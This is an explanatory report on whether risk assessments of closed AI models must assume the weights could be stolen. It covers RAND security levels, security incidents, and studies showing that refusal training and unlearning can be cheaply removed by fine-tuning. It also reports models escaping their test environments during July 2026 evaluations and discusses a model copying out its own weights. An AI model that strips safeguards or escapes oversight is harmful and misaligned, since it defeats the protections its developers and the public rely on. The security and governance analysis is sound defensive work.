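# Whether Risk Assessments of Closed AI Models Must Assume the Weights Could Be Stolen

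## What it means to assume a closed model could be stolen

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually keep them closed. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), and the model stays on computers the company controls. This lets the company sell access to a model that could do serious harm, because it can put filters between the model and the user. But anyone who copies the model gets it without the filters, and a risk assessment that relies on them would then understate the danger.

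Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two configurations of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Fable 5 is available to the general public. The difference is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a request, the system blocks it or passes it to an older, weaker model.

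The classifiers guard against what the model can do without them. In one test, Anthropic had six two-person teams, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models, spend 16 hours designing a defence for rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and the graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. The task was benign, but Anthropic considered the result its strongest single sign that the model might replace the rare experts a novel weapons programme needs. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of that threshold overall, though less clearly than earlier models did, and that the model could still materially improve a well-resourced team's chances of building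 a new biological weapon.

Anthropic released the model anyway and judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any earlier model, with significant uncertainty. In the same passage, it conceded that a determined and sophisticated state "could have a significant chance of accessing unsafeguarded Mythos 5 biological capabilities", for example by stealing the model.

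Other companies besides Anthropic have released models on these terms. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Weights, safeguards and exfiltration

A thief would copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware and alter it by training it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, while an open-weight model's weights may be downloaded by anyone.

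Some arrangements fall between closed and open, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. After that, more people can access the model, customise it and run it locally, and the developer can neither withdraw it nor monitor its use. Theft has the same effects, except that the thief may keep the copy private, so access may not widen. If the thief posts the weights online, the model is in effect open-weight.

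Developers combine two kinds of safeguards against misuse. Some are trained into the model, chiefly refusal of harmful requests, and are part of the weights. Others operate outside the model, including input and output filters, monitoring, and account bans. OpenAI, for instance, protects its Astra model against cyber abuse with trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection.

A safeguard outside the model works only on the traffic that passes through it, which has mattered even without a theft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated some 133 million exchanges there. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without the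 classifiers, and the developer cannot fix this afterwards. Refusals trained into the model remain in the stolen weights, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away.

The theft is usually called exfiltration, meaning the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's control. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, defines the term to include a model moving its own weights out of secure storage. It also lists insider threats, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies and accidental leaks.

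### Theft and jailbreaking

Stealing a model's weights differs from jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model answers what it should refuse. A jailbreaker never holds the weights and must go through the developer's interface, so the developer can log each attempt, ban the account, patch the weakness or, at worst, take the model offline. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, calls stealing weights "unauthorized access" and jailbreaking "unauthorized use" of access that the developer granted legitimately.

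Jailbreaking and weight theft call for different defences. Better filters make jailbreaking harder but do nothing to prevent theft. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that jailbreakers cannot use methods that alter the weights, such as deleting the internal pattern that produces refusals, because users of a closed model cannot reach its weights or internal states. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, whereas a thief has to get past the developer's security and then supply the hardware to run a very large model. Thieves are therefore likely to be fewer and more capable than jailbreakers.

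Some developers sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train a closed model further on their own data without receiving the weights. NIST warns that this too can weaken safeguards. Fine-tuning still belongs with jailbreaking rather than weight theft, because the developer runs the training and can withdraw the service.

### Three standards for counting theft

A risk assessment can account for theft in at least three ways, which people often treat as the same. The names below are for convenience, and neither the EU's code nor NIST's draft uses them.

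A *safeguards-off evaluation* measures what a model can do with its safeguards absent or removed, but does not by itself establish how much risk the model poses. For Fable 5, Anthropic ran expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helps people plan an attack on a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that this version could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding on its own did not change the "low" verdict, because the verdict concerned the model as deployed, behind its classifiers and security controls.

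A *theft-weighted assessment* counts theft as one route to harm, in proportion to its likelihood and its consequences. A rough formula helps:

overall risk = *R* + *p* × *H*

Here *R* is the expected harm from people who use the model through the guarded interface, *p* is the probability that someone steals the weights, and *H* is the expected harm if they do. *H* should count only the harm that the theft adds. A thief gains little from stealing a closed model if one of similar ability is already free to download. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Evaluating a model with its safeguards off provides evidence about *H* but not about *p*.

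Anthropic's reasoning about Fable 5 comes closest to this standard, though in words rather than numbers. The company granted that a state might well succeed if it tried, but discounted the danger because it did not assess that such states were prioritising the attempt, and because it did not think the risk of such access was higher than for other models on the market. The second reason is weak, because the risk may be significant for those models too. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first, and states' priorities could change quickly. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and added that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could accelerate them. The two statements are compatible, since a state can have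 such a programme without trying to steal this particular model. Still, a strict theft-weighted assessment would have to estimate *p* openly and say how far it could rise before the risk was no longer low.

A *theft-assumed assessment* judges risk as if the weights had already been stolen and the safeguards removed. In the formula, *p* becomes 1. Anthropic could then not count its classifiers or its vetting of partners as protection against a thief. It would have to justify the release assuming that a hostile state already had Mythos 5 without safeguards. It would probably have struggled to call that risk low, since it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic.

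Even so, a stolen model would not necessarily cause disaster. Anthropic's testers found the model poor at open-ended invention and at recovering from critical errors, and NIST points out that harm to the public often also depends on physical infrastructure and materials that no model provides. The danger also depends heavily on who steals the weights. A state that keeps its copy secret poses a different threat from a criminal who posts the weights online.

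Developers of open-weight models already face something like the theft-assumed standard, because they release the weights themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) requires them to analyse the altered versions that others could make of a model as well as the version they release. Their worst-case analysis must cover fine-tuning, merging with other models, the insertion of backdoors and other kinds of tampering. The question for closed models is whether their developers should have to do the same, even though they don't intend to release the weights.

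### Why a claim of safety from closed access is conditional

What a developer finally has to judge is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards and security have been taken into account. For a closed model with dangerous capabilities, the argument that this risk is acceptable usually runs as follows:

1. Without safeguards, the model could help someone cause grave harm.
2. Users reach the model only through an interface that blocks such help.
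3. Therefore the residual risk is acceptable.

Because the second premise is about users and the conclusion is about everyone, the developer must also assume that nobody obtains the weights, or that the chance is small enough to accept given the consequences. The argument therefore supports only the claim that the risk is acceptable if the weights stay protected. A developer who leaves out that condition has in effect set *p* to zero.

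A developer therefore cannot make up for poor security with better filters, because they lower *R* but leave *p* × *H* unchanged. When Anthropic refined Fable 5's biology classifiers in August 2026, it cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. That mattered a good deal to doctors and students but would make no difference to someone running a stolen copy. The proviso also carries over to the model's successor, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released with the same biological safeguards.

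A closed developer still has one advantage over an open-weight one. It can patch the model or pull it from distribution, as long as the weights have not been stolen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this option with the quick and irreversible spread of open weights.

### The rules in outline

Three documents matter most for whether developers must account for theft. The EU AI Act is binding law. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against cyber and physical attack, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission has had powers to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code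 of Practice* (2025). The second document is the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice that Samwald and colleagues drafted, called the EU Code here. It gives providers of these advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The third, NIST's draft of January 2025, is voluntary guidance for developers in the United States.

The EU Code and NIST's draft both seem to tie safeguards to security without telling developers to treat theft as certain. Signatories of the Code treat a model's vulnerability to exfiltration as a potential source of systemic risk, and NIST advises developers not to build a model that relies on confidentiality unless they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

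## Which safeguards survive the theft of a model's weights

A thief who copies a model's weights also gets some of its safeguards, but the rest stay on the developer's servers. The harm the theft adds, *H* in the formula above, depends partly on which safeguards the thief gets and how long they last. In a passage on weight security in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". This is a forecast, since the passage reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, so a thief could strip the safeguards from the most capable models. A thief also escapes the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to release models safely.

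RAND, a US research institute, wrote in its 2024 report on securing weights that stealing them would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Some restraint remains because one safeguard survives theft much better than the others.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | What becomes of it after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | On the developer's servers | Gone: the thief runs the model without them |
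| Monitoring | On the developer's servers | Gone: the developer no longer sees any requests |
| Account vetting and bans | At the developer's interface | Gone: the thief needs no account and decides who else gets access |
| Later updates | In new versions of the model or service | They never reach the copy |
| Refusal training | In the weights | It comes with the copy, but a little further training removes it |
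| Unlearning | In the weights | It comes with the copy, but further training can often restore the knowledge |
| Removal of dangerous material from training data | In what the model never learned | It lasts longest, but the thief can supply the missing knowledge |

### Safeguards outside the weights

Closed developers rely most on the safeguards in the first four rows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says its members rely more on measures applied after deployment than on experimental ways of removing dangerous abilities, because they can implement and assess the post-deployment measures more reliably. That is sensible for a service the developer controls, but it means that theft removes the strongest safeguards first.

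Theft could also weaken the safeguards on the original service. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. An exact copy would make this easier, because attackers could test jailbreaks on it unmonitored for months before trying them on the original service. The developer's filters would still apply there, but refusal training would offer less protection than before. In the formula, a theft could therefore raise *R* as well as add *H*.

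### Refusal training

Removing a model's refusals has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model Meta released in 2023.

Newer models have not fared much better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights each, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They tampered with each model in nine ways, mostly by retraining it on harmful examples. For each pairing of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and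 convincing the answer was.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller test on larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after retraining on just 64 harmful examples. These scores measure how willing the models were to answer and how plausible their answers were, not whether the instructions would work.

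When the researchers chose settings only to maximise harmfulness, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent. A thief would therefore want to search for settings that keep the model useful, as the researchers did, but software can automate the search.

Hardening helped little. TAR, which simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the original. Another method, Booster, cut the post-attack harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but only against a weak attack of at most 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2 per cent of the data. A thief has no reason to keep to those limits, and no defence in the study withstood a full-strength attack.

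OpenAI ran a more demanding experiment on gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general benchmarks held up. The team assumed an attacker with a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but that budget covers the whole campaign, including extra training in biology and hacking. The team did not separately estimate the cost of removing the refusals, which was only the first stage.

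The remaining training, on specialist biology data and in using a web browser, brought more modest gains. The model did substantially better on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the four internal biology tests, by a single point. A thief can therefore expect to unlock a model's existing capabilities fairly easily, but cannot count on making it much more dangerous than its developer did.

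Models stripped of their safeguards already circulate. A pilot study of terrorist misuse, reported in CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* in July 2026, found almost no guardrails left on "abliterated" open-weight models, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests.

### Unlearning and filtered training data

Removing knowledge from a model is more promising than training the model to refuse to provide it, because no one can extract knowledge the model lacks. Developers can try to remove the knowledge after training, through unlearning, or to keep it out from the start by filtering the training data.

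Unlearning trains a finished model to suppress particular knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that attackers may be able to reverse it with relatively modest effort, by fine-tuning the model on a small dataset, and that a model may reconstruct the suppressed knowledge from related facts. This is probably because unlearning hides knowledge more than it erases it.

The best evidence that a safeguard can survive the theft of a model's weights comes from filtering training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models knew much less about these topics and showed no loss of unrelated ability.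 The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas safeguards added after training typically fail within several hundred steps.

This is a smaller obstacle to a thief than it looks, though. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues grant that running it for longer would cost little. They think the main bottleneck would be good data, and say the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000. Needing such data might stop an amateur, but it probably wouldn't stop a state with its own weapons scientists.

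The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, blocked this. But no combination of defences survived fine-tuning together with information supplied in the prompt, and a thief could use both. The study is also limited because its models were small and not trained as assistants, and because multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-in topics are weak evidence of whether a model could help build a weapon.

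Filtering training data may achieve nothing unless it is thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in the training of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' result, because they removed nearly everything their filter caught, while OpenAI left about half in place.

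Thorough filtering makes a general-purpose model less useful to customers, since the same biology serves vaccine research. It also fits badly with selling different levels of access to one model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so the abilities that worried Anthropic's testers are in the file a thief would take, whatever Anthropic may have filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted customers' requests can reach, so that someone who stole only the weights would not get it.

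### Do the findings carry over to closed models?

Most of these experiments used open-weight models, because those are the only ones outsiders can alter. Applying the results to a stolen closed model is an inference, though some direct evidence supports it. For their comparison, Wallace and colleagues also gave o4-mini the training that removes refusals. *MAIAM* cites another team that removed a closed model's protections through the developer's fine-tuning service, with far less access than a thief would have. Anthropic also builds versions of its own closed models that do not refuse, as the first section described.

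Making a model larger does not seem to help the defender either. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capability grew with size. Larger models have more dangerous capability for safeguards to suppress, so removing the safeguards exposes more.

A joint assessment by the British and American government testing institutes gives an idea of how much a stolen closed model might add to what open-weight models already offer. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become open-weight, with those of leading US closed models whose system-level safeguards were off. On a simulated attack on a company network, the best closed models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. When given known flaws in the software that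 runs web code in the Chrome browser, the closed models gained full control on 20 of 41 tasks on average and Kimi K3 on none. Someone who stole a leading closed model in July 2026 would thus have gained hacking abilities that no downloadable model provided.

The inference is weaker in other respects. The largest model in the removal experiments described here had 405 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and retraining a model takes more hardware than running it. A closed developer might also have an unpublished defence that works, although the published ones give little reason to expect so. But a developer that never plans to release its weights has less reason to harden them, so a stolen closed model could be easier to strip of its safeguards than an open one. O'Brien and colleagues observe that several developers mention filtering their training data, but that none gives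 precise details of what it removed or how well this worked. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that a closed model's refusals would not survive theft, but they can say much less about what knowledge it lacks.

### What a thief still needs

A thief needs hardware to run stolen weights, which are a very large file. The weights of Kimi K3, for example, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the chipmaker AMD (2026) ran the model on eight of its data-centre processors. If the leading closed models are of similar size, most hobbyists could not get the hardware to run them, but a state, a company or a rich criminal group easily could.

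Software is a more difficult problem for a thief. Even for Kimi K3, a model whose developer wants people to use it, vLLM's *Kimi K3* guide calls for a specially built version of vLLM, a popular program for serving AI models. A thief would have to write the equivalent without help. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture but not much else. Turning that architecture into working code still takes engineers who understand large models. However, an intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to copy the developer's code, which would remove much of this problem.

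Running costs limit how widely a thief can use the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training stops growing while models use a hundred times more computing to answer each request. A thief operating at the scale of a leading AI company would then pay far more to run the model than its developer paid to train it. That expense would hinder a fraud or hacking campaign against millions of targets, which needs a great deal of computing, but it would offer less protection against a small team designing a pathogen, which might need only one running copy.

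Developers could in principle make a copied file useless by tying the weights to their own hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank what the field should work on. It ranked confidential computing, which shields weights inside protected parts of a chip while the model runs, fourth in importance and tamper-proof hardware for holding weights eighth. It lists both as work still to be done, so for now a risk assessment should assume that a thief can read stolen weights.

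### Private copies and published ones

Publishing the stolen weights removes most of these hurdles for everyone else. One capable person can strip out the model's refusals and write the serving code, and others then need only download both and find hardware to run them. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers, but that motivated people will find copies elsewhere.

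A thief may well prefer to keep the copy private, even though that means doing all the work alone. Banerjee points out that a thief could not match the original developer's prices, so selling access would bring little profit. A spy agency would have another reason for secrecy, because publishing the weights would give rivals the same advantage.

The thief's advantage fades because the stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft while other models improve. Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Kimi K3 fell well short of the best closed models on average, but it completed the whole simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best of those models completed it in six or seven. A private theft therefore gives the thief a head start of perhaps a year. During that time the developer may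 not know the copy exists, whereas after a public leak, software vendors and health authorities would at least know to prepare.

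## How well developers have been shown to protect weights

The chance of theft, *p* in the formula above, depends on who tries to steal the weights and how well the developer guards them. Most discussions of weight security use a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The best public evidence puts OpenAI and Anthropic around the middle of that scale, where a developer should be able to stop criminals but not a determined state. That evidence is thin, though, and mostly second-hand.

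### The RAND scale

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials, industry security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, to list 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. These include exploiting software flaws, using stolen credentials, coming in through a supplier, getting physical access to machines and recruiting an insider. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, follows the report in grouping the 38 into nine categories.

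Little of the list is speculative. The researchers included a route if they found that someone had used it against a real digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. Few of the precedents involve AI companies, but AI companies use the same kinds of computers and employ the same kinds of people as other organizations.

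RAND then had the experts estimate how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, and described a security level to match each class. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching class and any weaker class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
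| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | A hundred people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 4 is a bigger step up from level 3 than the budgets suggest, because a state, unlike a gang, can intercept communications, give its agents legal cover and place people inside a company or its suppliers.

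The defender also has some advantages. Because the weights are so large, their theft should be easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. If a developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at one megabyte per second, a file the size of Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, would take about 18 days to transfer. Few people or programs need to read the whole file, so a developer can also put the weights behind interfaces that let staff use the model without copying it. But developers can't use the simplest protection, disconnecting the model, because customers expect it to be online all the time.

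The scale has weaknesses as a measure of security. The feasibility estimates are rounded averages of expert opinion, most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND reports significant disagreements among them. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls the benchmarks for each level preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A level also indicates only roughly who would fail if they tried, not how many attackers are trying or how badly they want the weights, so it isn't a probability. For a developer at level 3, *p* could be very small if no state is interested and large if several are.

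RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to the know-how behind a model, including techniques and design knowledge. It identifies 44 routes of attack and proposes five matching levels. Know-how is harder to protect because it is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. It matters to weight theft because a thief needs working code to run a stolen model, as the previous section explained. A thief who also took the know-how could get the copy running sooner and might be able to improve it. RAND guesses that the lower levels align with practices most leading developers "might already be implementing".

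### The December 2026 reviews

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the paper that both companies were at or just below level 3, according to a Reuters account carried in The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not independently verify this, and neither company immediately replied to its request for comment.

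Reuters does not name the reviewers, but Anthropic's reported objection suggests that they were from RAND. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disputed how the *Financial Times* characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal was retelling the newspaper's story for a minor technology site, so the wording deserves some caution.

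If the objection is accurate, the ratings could be wrong in either direction. Outside reviewers would presumably have relied on interviews, published documents and whatever the companies chose to tell them. They could have missed unpublished defences and rated the companies too low, or taken the companies' descriptions at face value and rated them too high, since a control that exists on paper may not work or may not cover every copy of the weights.

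The objection is also narrow. Anthropic is not reported to have claimed to have reached level 4, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concedes that its security is not enough against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. RAND's level 3 covers insiders as well as criminal gangs, so a company that cannot reliably stop its more sophisticated insiders might well land "just below" that level.

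Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House's National Security Council and has looked into how both companies protect themselves, was blunter than the reviews. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports that she told the *Financial Times* the two companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it takes to stop a state like China. *Closing the AI Security Gap* separately describes the security of leading AI companies as broadly equivalent to level 3. These judgements agree closely, but they may not be independent, because people who work on this subject read the same documents and talk to the same insiders.

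Rosen thinks that to protect their weights better, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what employees can access, all of which could slow the development of new models. That gives each company a reason to wait for its competitors to go first. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

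AI companies are recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The article quotes the head of the security firm Strider, who says that states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. If he is right, the relevant attackers are those in the bottom two rows of the table, and the companies are not yet equipped to stop them.

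### Break-ins and leaks, but no confirmed theft

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider broke in and stole the weights of a leading closed model. The *International AI Safety Report* took this position as of December 2025, and the best-known incidents of 2026 do not change it, although several raised closely related concerns.

By RAND's count, a model that ranked among the best of its day has leaked permanently at least once, and perhaps twice. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on the internet, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had handed over the weights and a recipient passed them on, so neither leak is much evidence of how hard it is to break into a company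 that keeps its weights to itself. But they show that every extra holder of a copy, whether a research partner, a customer or a cloud provider, adds to *p*.

Intruders have also broken into AI companies without, as far as is known, taking any weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and stole private details of its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company had judged too dangerous for general release, on the day its limited release began. The group got in through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. By that account, they could use the model but did not obtain a copy, so Anthropic could still shut them out. The incident is more worrying as evidence about contractors, because another contractor's access might expose more than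 the use of a model.

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, a rival's model. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* treats the break-in as a sign of how vulnerable the leading companies are. Rao (2026) explains in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that it was part of a bug-hunting programme, so OpenAI had a chance to fix the flaws. Getting into a company's systems is also only one step towards its weights, which should be behind further barriers. Still, the team was much smaller than the ten professionals in RAND's third class of attacker.

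The escapes of July 2026 were a separate issue. The model-hosting site Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by one outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

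A model that "escapes" its test environment in this sense is still running on the developer's computers and sending commands to machines elsewhere. Exfiltration would require it to copy its weights out. Whether it acted on its own or an intruder manipulated it, the model would need both outside access and a way to read its own weights. The July incidents weaken one argument against that possibility, because they show that developers cannot assume they have blocked outside access and may discover a failure only afterwards.

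The lack of a confirmed theft is some evidence that criminals haven't stolen a leading model, because a criminal who had would probably try to sell it or hold it to ransom, and such a theft would be hard to hide for long. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one. A spy agency would keep its copy secret, the developer might not notice, and a developer that did notice might not say so. OpenAI told its staff about a 2023 break-in, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, more than a year later, when the *New York Times* reported it.

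### Copying a model through its answers

News reports often describe distillation by Chinese companies as stealing American models. In distillation, a company sends a model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains a different model to produce similar ones. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that AI companies based in China were systematically distilling leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

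Distillation copies some of a model's ability but none of its weights, so a risk assessment should treat it separately from weight theft. The copier has to use the guarded interface, where the developer can spot unusual traffic, close accounts and hide the model's reasoning. The same classifiers should also screen a request for help with a pathogen whether the user wants to grow it or to train another model on the answer, so the most dangerous answers should largely stay out of the copier's data. A thief with the weights would face none of these safeguards. Distillation therefore belongs mainly with *R* in the formula, the risk from people who use the interface.

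Distillation affects the risk of theft indirectly. The advisory is evidence that well-funded organisations badly want what these models can do, which makes it harder to assume that nobody is trying to steal the weights. But a company that can get most of the commercial benefit by querying a model has less reason to steal its weights. This matters less for a state that wants the abilities the filters hold back, because distillation is a poor way to get them. Distillation also helps other developers catch up, so it may reduce *H* by shortening the time for which a stolen model is worth more than a freely available one.

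### What AI attackers change

In 2024, RAND defined its classes of attacker by the number of people, the time and the money behind an operation. All three are less reliable guides to what an attacker can do now that AI models can hack.

The strongest evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the UK AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. This one imitated a company's network, which the institute had hardened and left without a deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network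 until April.

That cost is well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumed for an amateur, but RAND expected original research against a hardened network to come from much better-funded attackers. This suggests that an attacker's budget is no longer much of a guide to their skill.

The test had limits, which the institute states and which matter a great deal for theft:

- Nobody was defending the network. A real developer's security team would be watching for intruders, and much of the protection around weights depends on noticing a large transfer in time to stop it.
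- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, so the test says less about how they would get in from outside.
- The models ran with their safeguards off. An ordinary customer could not use them this way, though their developer could, and so could anyone who stole them.

The network also did not belong to an AI developer. The result shows that a model can take over a well-built network if no one intervenes, but it does not establish how often a model would succeed in stealing a leading model's weights.

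Attackers outside the laboratory also seem to be using AI. In its report of 4 December, Reuters also relayed a *New York Times* story that hackers tied to China were suspected of using Artex, an AI-powered tool that automates attacks, to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters could not verify this story either, and The Jerusalem Post notes that China has historically denied such allegations. If the story is true, AI-assisted attackers have breached organisations with decades of experience defending themselves against foreign spies, more than AI companies have.

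Defenders have the same tools, and a developer can use its strongest model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before anyone else has access to that model. This advantage is incomplete because repairs take time, suppliers have to make some of them, and no software patch will stop a bribed employee. The safest conclusion for a risk assessment is that security ratings now go out of date quickly. Defences that would probably have stopped ten professionals in 2024 may not stop ten professionals with a 2026 model, so a developer's rating could fall even if its defences stay the same.

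### What would count as proof

Developers mostly offer evidence of effort, such as hires, budgets and lists of controls. An assessor who wants to know *p* also needs evidence of how well those efforts protect the weights.

Certification is the most familiar kind of outside check. Under common standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an outside firm checks that a company has security controls and follows them. This should catch careless companies, and passing probably corresponds to the lower levels of RAND's scale. But neither standard tests whether the controls would defeat a particular attacker, and neither was written for model weights. A certificate for level 3 or 4 would be stronger evidence, but somebody would first have to turn RAND's preliminary benchmarks into pass-or-fail requirements.

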